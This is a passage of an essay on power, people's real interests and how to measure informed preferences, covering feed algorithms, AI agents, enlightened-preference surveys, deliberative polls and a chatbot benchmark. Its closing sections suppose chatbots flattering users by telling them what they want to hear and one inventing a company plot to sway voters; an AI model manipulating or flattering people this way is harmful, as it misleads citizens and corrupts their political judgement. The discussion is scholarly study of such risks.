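With enough repetition they might have. After a year of warm water, Ana may find the sea unpleasantly cold, or she may have lost touch with the people she used to swim with. If she went back to the beach once the company restored the plain list, the app had only been steering her choices. If she kept booking the pool, she might have a new want or just a habit, and asking whether she would mind losing the beach would help to tell which. Mills also cites Smith and Villiers-Botha, who argue that children need protection from hypernudges because their preferences are still developing.

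Experiments on social media feeds have tried something like this with political attitudes, and the early results suggested that feeds have little effect. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two 2023 studies of Facebook and Instagram. One reduced how much users saw from like-minded sources, and the other reduced how many reshared posts they saw. Neither made users' attitudes less polarized.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found an effect that such experiments could have missed. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The study had nearly 5,000 participants, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic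 one made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Switching in the other direction had little effect.

The attitudes lasted after the algorithm was turned off, but this doesn't show that people's wants had changed, because some of the algorithm's influence lasted too. It had led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch to a chronological feed. Turning it off therefore didn't restore the baseline, which is the feed these users would have had if they had never been exposed to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues also found no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The algorithm changed people's sense of which issues were urgent and their opinions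 about current events, and those can change without any change in what someone fundamentally wants.

The result makes the 2023 findings less reassuring. Many people in those experiments had already used an algorithmic feed, so it may have influenced them before the researchers changed anything.

Other researchers have altered what a ranking favours. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites work in which users disliked the other party more when hostile partisan posts were moved up their feed, and less when the posts were moved down. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers tested five rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, who installed a browser extension. Four of the rankings aimed to reduce polarization, one of them by favouring posts that challenge political stereotypes, and the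 fifth added news. The researchers report that rankings of this kind can reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement.

These experiments are good evidence that the order of posts affects political attitudes, but weaker evidence for Yeung's argument, which is about a loop that adapts to each person. X's algorithm differs from a chronological feed in many ways besides personalization, and it might have changed opinions just as much by showing everyone the same activists. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* comes closer to testing Yeung's argument. It reports a controlled experiment on rankings that were personalized and also rewarded engagement, but it examined the joint effect of these two features, so it doesn't show how much personalization contributes by itself.

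### When an agent makes the choice

Yeung distinguished systems that guide a decision from systems that make it, and wrote about the first kind. AI agents that shop, book and filter for their users belong partly to the second. Suppose Ana stops opening the app and tells an assistant to book something pleasant every Saturday. If it books the pool, it hasn't nudged her, because she never saw any options. She may still love the sea, but that no longer affects where she goes. This is closer to the control over the agenda that Bachrach and Baratz described than to shaping what she wants.

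This could later shape what Ana wants. She now has fewer chances to discover what she likes, and the assistant learns her tastes from Saturdays it arranged itself. If it treats her lack of complaint as satisfaction, it also makes the assumption Lukes objected to, that people who raise no grievance must agree.

An agent could also protect her by ignoring the neighbours card, checking every beach on the coast and reordering her social media feed as she asked. Whether she can have such an agent depends on other companies, as Gamba and colleagues argue from the history of ad blockers. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of its Chrome browser's interface for extensions. Google still allowed ad blockers but limited the number and complexity of their filtering rules, citing security and performance. People who wanted stronger blocking had to switch browsers.

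Many agents connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024 and later donated to an industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation. Platform providers sit on the foundation's governing board, but user organizations have no formal standing there. Gamba and colleagues fear that the board's technical decisions will limit whose interests agents can serve, though they think users and the public can still challenge those decisions. Their evidence comes from older tools, not from experiments on agents. With spam filters, for example, inboxes improved substantially while people's organized ability to contest the blocking collapsed, which suggests that users could lose influence without minding. Ana might likewise enjoy every Saturday her assistant books but have no way to challenge how it chooses them.

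## Is there a fact about what people really want?

Ana may enjoy every Saturday her assistant books for her, but the arrangement could still work against her interests, depending on what interests are. Commentators face the same problem when they complain that people vote against their own interests. McCoy observes that these commentators assume there is a standard for judging people's political preferences and that outsiders can know it.

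Theorists have proposed several standards for identifying a person's interests. Her interests may be whatever she says she wants, what she would choose after trying the alternatives, or what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. They may also be things that all people need, whether or not they want them.

### Taking people at their word

Dahl, Polsby and the other pluralists identified interests with stated preferences. There is a good case for this. A steelworker knows more about his debts and his children than a visiting political scientist does, and he has to live with whatever is decided. Researchers can also apply the rule by asking people what they want. Polsby accepted that, by this rule, two workers of the same class have conflicting interests if they disagree about a policy. In a passage that Lukes cites, the German sociologist Theodor Geiger wrote that "religious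 mania alone speaks" when Marx credits the proletariat with true interests independent of its members' wishes.

This distrust came from political experience. *Old Debate Renewed* describes regimes that treated conflict within a society as a disease the authorities had to purge. Liberal democrats responded by denying that there was any social whole whose interest a government could know, and they took a lack of open conflict as evidence of repression. Lukes drew much the same inference, but about American cities.

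The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the classic warning about appeals to a person's "real self" in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He distinguished negative freedom, which depends on how many options are open to you, from positive freedom, which means being master of your own life. The second idea can lead people to divide a person into a rational "real self" and a lower self of impulses and passing desires that the real self ought to rule. A ruler can then claim to speak for his subjects' real selves and say that the people he forces are obeying their own will.

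Berlin allowed that it can be right to coerce people for the sake of something like public health, which they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objected to the further claim that they are therefore not being coerced. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. A politician does this if he announces that the people of Saltmere really oppose the fence when they say they are glad of it. He would avoid it by saying that they support the fence but are wrong about what it will do to them.

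In 1974, Lukes asked how his theory should treat cases where A overrides B's wishes for the sake of B's real interests. One answer was that the power relation ends as soon as B recognizes those interests. He admitted that this could look like a licence for paternalist tyranny. The other answer was that B always has a real interest in autonomy, so nearly all control over an unwilling person counts as harmful. Lukes was attracted to the second answer but adopted the first, relying on the condition that B must be the one who recognizes the interests.

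The political scientist Colin Hay complained in 1997 that Lukes's theory was condescending, because it assumes that an academic in an ivory tower can see what is good for a deluded citizen. He also objected to its method. If analysts use their own values to decide what people's real interests are, they will end up presenting those values as findings about power. Hay wanted people with different values to be able to agree on who has power before arguing about whether it is a bad thing.

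Lukes had already said that all three views of power rest on moral judgments. *Power and Luck* (2012), which defends him, replies to Hay that this is also true of definitions that theorists present as purely analytic. In *On 'Interests' in Politics* (1972), the political theorist William Connolly argued that every serious definition of interests refers to people's wants, preferences or purposes, and favours wants formed in some conditions over wants that might have formed in others. Hay is right that analysts should declare their values, but counting stated preferences also involves a value judgment, because it favours the wants that people happen to have now.

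The pluralist view also implies that something people often say makes no sense. A resident who supported the fence and then lost her winter job might say, "I thought it would be good for me, and it wasn't." She means that the fence was never in her interests, but if her interests were simply her stated preferences, it was in her interests until she changed her mind.

### Choosing after trying both

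Connolly's definition fits her remark. As a first approximation, he proposed that policy x is more in a person's interest than policy y if she would choose the results of x for herself after experiencing the results of both. In Saltmere, a resident would live for some years with the fence and some years without it, and then decide for herself. Researchers could roughly approximate this test by asking people who have lived in both kinds of town.

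The test fails if the experience changes what people prefer. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will wish she were single if she marries and will wish she were married if she stays single. A Saltmere resident may have the opposite problem and come to prefer whichever arrangement she has lived with most recently. Her answer would then depend on whether her trial ended with the fenced years or the open beach. To avoid this, she would need to keep both experiences in mind and weigh them fairly, which is hard.

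Lukes's condition of relative autonomy deals with a different worry, that A's power may be affecting the choice. Ted Benton, an early critic whom Lukes quotes at length in 2005, asked how anyone would know when enough of that power had been removed. Suppose the hotel company stops funding the newspaper. It still employs half the town, and people remember twenty years of articles about dirty sand. If the company left altogether, a church or a political party might take its place. Benton also asked why autonomy should be the condition that counts, since it is chosen by the observer rather than the people concerned. He doubted, too, that someone imagined with a quite different upbringing would still be the same person. Another critic, Alan Bradshaw, thought that removing one influence after another would lead to "a ridiculously barren, asocial arena".

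These objections are serious if a researcher is trying to find out what someone would want without any influence from power. They matter less if the researcher removes one influence and asks the same people again, because that comparison doesn't depend on what a person outside any society would want. But a free choice can still be a bad one. For example, someone the company has never influenced might support the fence because of a rumour about sharks.

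### What a better-informed person would want

The full-information standard is meant to deal with the rumour. The philosopher Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Loeb (1995) summarizes as roughly the greatest possible criticism and correction by facts and logic. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) describes his example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask which job he would prefer after the therapy.

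Peter Railton, another American philosopher, asked instead what the informed person would want his uninformed self to want. Murphy (1999) points out that only Railton's theory concerns wants about wants, and that Railton requires full information, whereas Brandt requires knowledge of established facts.

Railton made the change because a fully informed person may not need what an uninformed person needs. Someone who is lost needs a map, for example, but would have no use for one if she were fully informed. If her interests were whatever she would want for herself when fully informed, a map would not be in her interests even while she was lost. This kind of mistake is called the conditional fallacy, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the procedure that Railton designed to avoid it. Railton imagines a person, A, and an improved version, A+, who has complete and vivid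 knowledge of A and no defects of reasoning. A+ is then asked what he would want A to seek in A's actual circumstances. Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so the informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

On this view there is a fact about Lonnie's interests, whatever he or his doctor believes. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, notes that Railton took non-moral value to consist of natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Political theorists use a similar idea. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* defines interests as what citizens would prefer if they had access to all information, including information about one another. Survey researchers have tried to estimate such preferences.

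For a political preference, the standard comes to a procedure with four steps.

1. Take the person as she is, with her own tastes, abilities and circumstances, and write down what she says she wants.
2. Imagine a copy of her who knows every fact that bears on the question, as vividly as if she had lived through it, and who makes no mistakes in reasoning.
3. Ask the copy what she would want the actual person to want, given that the actual person will go on living her own life.
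4. Compare the two answers. If they differ, the stated preference is not in the person's interests.

Ruth cleans rooms at the Saltmere hotel and tells the pollster that she is glad of the fence. She earns £4,000 over the winter. She believes that without a fence there is a 50% chance that the hotel will close for the winter, and that with one the chance is 10%. On average, then, she expects the fence to save her

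(0.50 − 0.10) × £4,000 = £1,600 a year.

She thinks the beach is dirty, so it is worth only about £200 a year to her. The figures are illustrative, since few people put a price on a beach. Given what she believes, it makes sense for her to support the fence.

Ruth's copy has read the company's accounts and knows that the chance of closure without a fence is really 12%. The fence therefore saves Ruth only 0.02 × £4,000, or £80, which is less than the £200 at which she already values the beach, so the copy wants Ruth to oppose the fence. The copy also knows that the water is clean and that Ruth would value the beach at £500 after a summer of swimming, but the corrected chance of closure is enough on its own to change the answer.

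If the accounts had confirmed the company's warning, the fence would have been worth £1,600 to Ruth, and her copy would have agreed with her, however much the company had paid the newspaper. One merit of the standard is that people can use it to find that a preference formed under influence does the person no harm.

The copy corrected a figure that an accountant could check. She also predicted how Ruth would feel after an experience Ruth has not had, and philosophers have criticized this part most.

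### Can one person know enough?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable. The informed person has to know what each possible life is like from the inside, but some experiences rule out others. For example, the experience of someone who grew up Amish and knows little of how other people live depends partly on not knowing, so a person who knows all the alternatives cannot have it. She might live each life in turn, forgetting the others as she goes, and get all her memories back at the end, but she would then be remembering the sheltered life as someone who knows the alternatives.

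Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that how a life feels depends on the character of the person living it. A shy woman and a confident one will experience the same public meeting quite differently. Nobody is both shy and confident, so the copy could not fully know both experiences.

The best reply is to narrow the comparison. Ruth's copy only has to compare a fence with no fence, and she can do that without knowing every life Ruth might have led. The objection is then much weaker for ordinary policies. But Rosati points out that these accounts were appealing partly because they were meant to compare whole ways of life. Lukes's theory was meant to do that too. His best cases are women brought up to submit to their husbands. For them the alternative is a life that would have made them different people, and the full-information standard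 is least reliable for comparisons of that kind.

A second difficulty is that the informed copy, after learning so much, may no longer care about the same things as Ruth. If the copy had come to love pure mathematics, for example, she might find beaches a waste of time. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Ruth could therefore reasonably ask why she should defer to the copy.

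Railton's advisor version helps because it relies on what the copy would want for Ruth, who has no interest in mathematics, rather than on what the copy would enjoy herself. But the copy might not be kind. Sobel suggests that an informed self could see the actual self much as we see someone with severe brain damage, and think her better off dead. We can rule this out by requiring the copy to want what is good for Ruth, but the theory was supposed to define what "good for Ruth" means.

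Rosati also objects that the standard starts from a person's current motives, although people have ideals about who they want to be that can conflict with their motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that such ideals are themselves among a person's motives. If Ruth wants to become braver, her copy will start with that wish. This is a good answer, but nothing guarantees that the copy will still have that wish after its education.

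The order of learning may matter too. Suppose the copy first hears about a child who drowned at Saltmere and then about thirty years of happy summers. She may think of every later swim as a risk. If she hears about the summers first, the drowning may strike her as a rare tragedy. Velleman made the related objection to Brandt that people can represent the same facts in many ways, which will not all move them equally. A graph of drownings and a photograph of a drowned child may convey the same event, and Brandt gives no way to tell which the therapy should use. So there may be several fully informed Ruths who disagree with one another.

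A defender can say that something is in Ruth's interests only if she would want it however the facts were reasonably ordered and presented. If her answer would depend on the order or presentation, there is no fact about what she really wants. I see no reason to reject a theory for leaving such gaps, since "tall" is also vague and some people are still plainly tall. Ruth would probably oppose the fence if she read the company's real accounts, whatever order she read them in.

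### Wants that survive the facts

Another problem matters more to Lukes than any of these. The more thoroughly power has formed a want, the less likely the full-information standard is to expose it. Brandt accepted that a desire is not irrational if it survives repeated review of the facts, and some desires left by childhood training may do so. If the education in submission that Mill described worked well enough, a wife's wish to submit would survive every fact her copy could learn, and Brandt would have to call it rational.

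According to *Against Utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's paper, defenders of these theories usually hold that the ideal person's response makes something good, rather than being a sign of some independent truth about what is good. They therefore can't answer that a fully informed woman would see that submission is bad for her. Anyone who thinks that submission would be bad for the wife even if she still wanted it once fully informed has already moved to an objective account.

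### What people need, whatever they want

On an objective account, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Gilabert, in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, describes ideology as attitudes that help sustain a bad social order by making it seem legitimate. An order can be bad because it leaves people worse off than they could and should be. Since this standard does not depend on what people want, teaching them to want less does not satisfy it.

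The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has the most developed version. She lists ten central capabilities, among them bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and control over one's environment, and argues that every person should have at least a minimum of each. Lukes describes two of the Indian women Nussbaum writes about. One had a violent, alcoholic husband and did not feel that he was wronging her. The other did heavy work at a brick kiln where women could never learn the skills or get the promotions open to men, and she thought this natural. Neither woman had a grievance that Bachrach and Baratz could have recorded. Nussbaum can say that both were badly off without working out what they would want if they knew more.

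People's contentment is weak evidence of what they really want because it may reflect an adaptive preference, Elster's term for a desire that has shrunk to fit what is available, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The desire changes without the person noticing, unlike in learning or in the deliberate training of desires that Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The distinction matters because adjusting to circumstances is often sensible, and a man of fifty who has stopped wanting to be a professional footballer, for example, has not suffered an injustice.

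Elster had another reason to doubt that rulers produce resignation on purpose. He thought resignation was essentially a by-product, a state that people prevent by trying to bring it about, as insomniacs do when they try to fall asleep. Lukes was not convinced, and he was probably right, because people can sometimes produce in others a state they can't produce in themselves by trying, as when a parent with insomnia puts a child to sleep.

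If someone's preferences are adaptive, her wants are a poor guide to her interests, but we still don't know what those interests are. The woman at the kiln might have become resigned to her job and still have been right that a fight over promotion wasn't worth the trouble. Nussbaum needs her list to say that the woman was worse off than she should have been, and this again raises Berlin's and Hay's question of who writes the list.

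She answers that governments should secure the capabilities and leave people free not to use them. Someone who is fasting, unlike someone who is starving, has food available. This handles one of Lukes's hardest cases, the Christian who refuses life-saving treatment because she believes accepting it would damn her. She has the capability as long as the treatment is available. Under the full-information standard, an analyst would first have to establish whether her belief about damnation was true.

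The safeguard reduces the risk that Berlin feared, but it doesn't show that the list is right. It also leaves many political disputes outside the list's scope. Ruth can play in the park if she loses the beach, and she can still vote, so the fence probably doesn't push her below any minimum. Nussbaum could object, though, if the company sacked people for speaking at council meetings.

### Which accounts can support the charge

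Even if the company created Ruth's want, anyone who accuses it of dominating her still has to show that the want works against her interests. The accounts differ on what would show this.

| Account of interests | What would show that the fence is against Ruth's interests | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Nothing, as long as she says she is glad of it | People cannot be wrong about their own interests |
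| Choice after experience | She lives with and without the fence and chooses the open beach | The experience does not itself decide the answer |
| Relative autonomy | She opposes the fence once the company's influence is gone | Someone can tell when it is gone, and what replaces it is harmless |
| Full information | Her informed copy would want her to oppose it | The copy is still enough like Ruth to speak for her |
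| Capabilities | The fence pushes her below a minimum | There is a list of goods that holds for everyone |

A pluralist cannot make the charge while Ruth is content. The full-information standard supports it best when her want depends on a false belief about something checkable, such as the hotel's accounts, because nobody then has to imagine her living several lives at once. Such a case fits Lukes's later account of false consciousness as the result of a power to mislead. The capability account supports the charge when people have adjusted to severe deprivation, as the woman at the kiln had, even if full information would not change what they want.

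Neither theory covers every case that Lukes had in mind. Suppose Ruth has read the accounts and the water tests, has enough to live on, and has swum all summer. She no longer cares for the sea, though she would have cared for it if the newspaper and the school had left her alone. I can find no good reason in any of these theories to say that the fence now harms her. She might still complain that the company had no right to make her into someone who doesn't mind the fence, but that would be a complaint about where her want came from.

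## Measuring what an informed public would prefer

Researchers can't interview an informed copy of Ruth, so they study real people to estimate what people would prefer with better information. Some compare the opinions of people who know a lot about politics with those of similar people who know little. Others survey a random sample, brief its members, let them debate for a weekend and then survey them again.

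Researchers often treat the results as estimates of people's interests. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), the political scientist Scott Althaus describes the view that people's interests are what they would prefer if they were fully informed, and quotes Jane Mansbridge's version of it. In her version, being fully informed includes the hindsight people would have if they could live out each choice before making it, which is close to Connolly's test. No survey can give people that hindsight, so the available measures are cruder than the idea behind them.

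### Giving everyone a perfect score

An enlightened preference is a survey researcher's estimate of what people would prefer if they knew more about politics. In 1996, Larry Bartels published influential estimates for American presidential elections, and Althaus applied the approach to policy questions. The method has three steps.

1. Ask a large sample for their opinions, their age, income, education and so on, and give them a short quiz about politics. A British quiz might ask whether the Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation.
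2. Fit a statistical model that predicts each person's opinion from the quiz score and the other characteristics. The model can let knowledge matter more for some kinds of people than for others.
3. Raise everyone's score to the maximum, leave everything else about them unchanged, and average the model's new predictions.

Take Saltmere residents of the same age, sex, income and education, and suppose that 70% of them do badly on the quiz. Of these, 40% support opening the beach to everyone. Among the 30% who do well, 60% support it. The group as a whole stands at

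0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 60% = 46%.

The model assumes that people with low scores would answer like people with high scores if they knew as much. The enlightened figure is therefore 60%, and the 14-point difference is called an information effect.

"Fully informed" means much less here than it did for Railton. *Why information matters in politics*, a guide to the method, uses a four-question quiz and treats a perfect score as fully informed. Of 34,366 British respondents, 15,667 (46%) already met that standard.

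### How much knowledge seems to matter

*Political Knowledge*, by the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, gathers the main estimates. Across Althaus's survey questions, actual and enlightened opinion differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The informed public he modelled was more dovish in foreign policy and less conservative about the environment and equal rights, but more conservative about morality and the limits of government. Bartels found that incumbent presidents did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have done with fully informed voters. In similar models, full information changed the likely outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. In Ahlstrom-Vij's own model of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, full information shifted the vote 4.3 points towards Remain.

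The effects on individual votes are larger than the effects on the total, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Bartels estimates in *How smart is the American voter?* that people's actual choices fall about halfway between those they would have made if fully informed and those they would have made by tossing a coin.

These estimates weakened a popular defence of ignorant voters, which is that shortcuts such as party labels and endorsements lead them to the choice they would make if they were informed. If the shortcuts worked perfectly, information effects would be zero. Samuel Popkin suggested that Mexican American voters had good reason to distrust President Ford in 1976 after he bit into a tamale without removing the husk. Bartels wrote that he didn't know whether this was a reliable sign of how Ford would treat them, and he thought Popkin didn't know either.

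Information effects may also be shrinking. In *Do We Live in a “Post-Truth” Era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij looked for a decline between 2004 and 2016, on the theory that facts matter less to people's politics than they used to. He found a decline in the United States for party preference and for views on immigration, same-sex adoption and gun laws. This fits his theory, but it also fits a more optimistic one, that less informed people have found better shortcuts.

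### The same gap without any effect of knowledge

The method assumes that people with low scores would think like people with high scores if they knew more. But nobody assigned the scores at random, and people who follow politics differ from those who don't in ways a survey may not record.

Suppose that some people in Saltmere dislike being told what to do. They follow politics because they enjoy quarrelling with the council, and they object to fences. Among these people 70% support the open beach, and among everyone else 30% do, whatever they know. If the awkward ones make up a quarter of the people with low scores and three-quarters of those with high scores, the results are these:

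| | Low scores (70% of the group) | High scores (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who dislike being told what to do | 25% | 75% |
| Support among them | 70% | 70% |
| Support among the others | 30% | 30% |
| Total support | 40% | 60% |

The model produced its enlightened 60% from these same figures. But in this town knowledge has no effect on support, which would stay at 46% even if the council taught everybody the answers to the quiz.

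Researchers can reduce the problem by controlling for more characteristics, or by giving extra weight to people such as the few well-informed respondents who left school early, so that the informed and uninformed groups look alike. Both techniques balance the groups only on characteristics the survey measured. Controlling for too much is also a mistake. A person's party may be partly a result of what she knows, and if so, a model that holds party constant will hide some of the effect of knowledge.

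Some evidence supports the worry. In surveys from the five American presidential elections between 1992 and 2008, a model that replaced the quiz score with the number of adults in a respondent's household still produced an apparent "effect" in three of the five, though household size should have little to do with how informed a person's vote is. Differences in values, such as attitudes to authority and equality, produced shifts often hard to tell from the supposed effects of information.

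The political scientist Arthur Lupia criticizes the quizzes themselves. He thinks they test what academics and journalists find important, and asks what good it does an ordinary citizen to know the Chief Justice's name. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that the questions work like a medical test. Competent voters tend to know that Parliament has more than 100 members, even though knowing it doesn't make anyone a competent voter.

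That is a good defence of the quiz as a way to find informed people, but it helps less with step 3. A high score may be as much a sign of curiosity, confidence or strong party loyalty as of being informed, and raising everyone's score in the model raises all of these together. The philosopher Michael Hannon adds that politically knowledgeable people may be more inclined to reason their way back to what their side already thinks. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that such stubbornness can protect people who are surrounded by lies. Even if he is right, the enlightened figure then partly measures stubbornness.

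A worse problem for Lukes's purposes is that the model uses the best-informed people in a society as the baseline for everyone else, so it can't detect an influence that reached them too. In Saltmere, the best-informed people have probably read the local newspaper most closely, and the hotel company has been paying for it for twenty years. They know who chairs the council and how its committees work, but they have also read the most articles about broken glass. Their opinion of the beach would therefore count as the enlightened one in the model.

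### One fact at a time

A researcher can avoid comparing different kinds of people by giving a fact to a randomly chosen half of a sample. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, did this alongside an ordinary survey analysis, using facts such as the direction of the crime rate and the share of the American budget that goes to foreign aid. The facts significantly changed people's political judgments. Quizzes on general political knowledge had largely missed this effect, since someone can name every member of the cabinet and still be wrong about crime. New facts had the greatest effect on people who already knew the most about politics.

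Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the statistical models, provided that people understand the fact. Foreign aid is the standard example of public ignorance. Florida State University (2026) notes that Americans have believed for decades that it takes a large portion of the federal budget, when it takes 1% or less. But *Public Ignorance or Elitist Jargon* shows that many people use "foreign aid" to include military spending overseas. Someone who uses the phrase that way may hear the correct figure and conclude that overseas bases cost almost nothing. If she changes her mind as a result, her new preference rests on a misunderstanding and shouldn't be called enlightened.

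Knowing more also doesn't always change what people want. *Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (2025) found that knowledge of climate policy had a limited influence on support for it, and that people's existing commitment to the environment mattered more. We would expect this if facts mainly change wants that rest on a mistake about means. Ruth supported the fence because she was wrong about the chance of losing her winter wages, but someone who supports it because she likes quiet isn't relying on a figure that could be corrected.

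Instead of choosing the fact, a researcher could pay people to find out whatever they think is relevant. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) sets out a theory of how this might work. Before the residents of Saltmere vote on the fence, each would bet on the margin, with a large reward for accuracy. Although the bet is about how everyone votes, a resident who thinks that her interests and her neighbours' tend to go together can improve it by reading the accounts and working out what the fence would do to her. Any remaining mistakes should then be unrelated to one another, so they would average out in a large group.

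They also prove a limit on what such schemes can measure. A scheme of this kind can recover the average value that people would put on something once informed, if participants settle into the right pattern of behaviour. For other statistics, such as how many people would buy a product at a given price, no scheme can guarantee to do even as well as a planner who ran no scheme and knew only what the participants believed beforehand. The share of residents who would favour the fence, the kind of figure pollsters usually report, seems to be one of these other statistics. The theory also assumes that each person has a value she could discover with finite resources, and critics of the full-information standard would dispute that for larger choices than a fence.

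### A weekend of argument

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s. The organizers survey a random sample of the public and send its members briefing materials that people on different sides have checked for balance. The participants then meet, usually for a weekend, to discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and put their groups' questions to experts who disagree with each other. At the end they answer the first survey again, privately and without having to reach a group verdict.

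In *Considered Opinions*, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell wrote that the British polls were meant to narrow the gap between actual and well-informed opinion. At the first national poll, held in Manchester in 1994, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. Net changes that large on a single question are not rare, although opinion on many questions hardly moves.

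The method has one great advantage over the statistical model: it follows the same people throughout. A fixed trait, such as a love of arguing with the council, can't explain why someone changed her mind between Friday and Sunday. But other things happen in the group over the weekend besides learning, and *Measuring Learning in Informative Processes* examines how much of the change comes from each. To test whether the people who learned most also changed their opinions most, researchers need a measure of learning. What people know at the end is a better measure than the gain between two quiz scores, which is only weakly related to what they really learned.

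One of the other things is social pressure. Imagine that Ruth's discussion group includes her supervisor from the hotel. Her answers to the final questionnaire are private, but her supervisor hears what she says in the discussion. If she and the other cleaners say only what Scott would call their public transcript, the group won't hear the case against the company from the people who know it best. A good moderator can get quiet people to talk, but can't promise that their jobs are safe if they do.

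Whoever writes the briefing materials has some control over the agenda, a form of power that Bachrach and Baratz thought Dahl had missed in his study of New Haven. A balanced booklet on whether Saltmere should have a fence may give ten pages to each side without mentioning that the council could tax the hotel in summer to pay its staff in winter. Participants may raise the idea themselves, but the survey at the end won't include it, so whoever writes the questions also keeps some control over the agenda.

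Fishkin and colleagues found that about a year after America in One Room, a 2019 weekend deliberative poll of more than 500 American voters, participants still differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. This shows that the weekend had a lasting effect, but not that each opinion about policy survived. If an opinion does fade, it is hard to know why. The group may have pushed someone into it, or she may have gone home to the same newspaper that had shaped her earlier opinion.

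Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, used both methods on the same people. The model and the deliberative poll both indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion on several prominent issues, which supports the general claim that information matters. But two methods can agree on this and still give different estimates of what an informed public would want.

### Comparing chatbots with a deliberative poll

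When a chatbot changes someone's political opinion, people will disagree about whether the change was for the better. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to avoid this dispute by testing whether conversations with AI models move people's opinions in the same directions as deliberative polls did.

The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six topics concerned taxes, benefits, energy, climate targets and voting. The other six, from a forum that bears Meta's name, were about how chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of participants discussed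 their topic with the model, while the rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. Everybody rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

The researchers instructed the models only not to reveal their names, so the study did not measure how persuasive a model can be when told to persuade. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot ones, though some of this change will be due to people answering the same question slightly differently the second time.

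Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in the conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such association, so answering the survey twice or simply using a chatbot is unlikely to explain the result. However, the travel group was only a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect there.

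The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some much better than others and rated GPT-5 lower than the rest on most qualities.

Deliberative polls had brought participants' opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points. After the conversations with AI models, that gap was practically unchanged (up 0.03), and opinions in general had spread out slightly, though not by significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a stranger from the other party would, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the conversations lacked the part of a deliberative poll that makes people deal with opponents.

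All the participants were American, and the polls will go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed too much since the last poll on it.

### Would agreement make the influence legitimate?

Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural, because people who disagree about taxes might still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change minds. But they compare the outcomes of two procedures. Suppose a deliberative poll in Saltmere moves opinion 12 points against the fence because residents study the hotel's accounts. One chatbot explains the same accounts, another invents a plan by the company to close the harbour, and each also moves opinion 12 points against the fence. The two chatbots would get the same result on the benchmark, though the first persuaded people and the second manipulated them.

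The researchers concede that a model may influence people differently than a discussion does, and they present a match only as a first reason to think the influence acceptable. Even that may be too generous, because experts write or vet the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, and AI models learn from large amounts of text by similar experts. If both leave out the same option, their agreement is no evidence that the option was bad. A model could also push people the wrong way on several of the 65 proposals, including the few its developer cares about, without removing the overall association.

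A mismatch doesn't prove manipulation either. A chatbot that mentions the tax on summer guests, which the booklet left out, could move people away from the poll's result by informing them better. So Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences case by case, especially those that would benefit the company that made the model. They also advise against training models to match the polls. Such training would reward a model for moving people to the poll's result by any means that worked.

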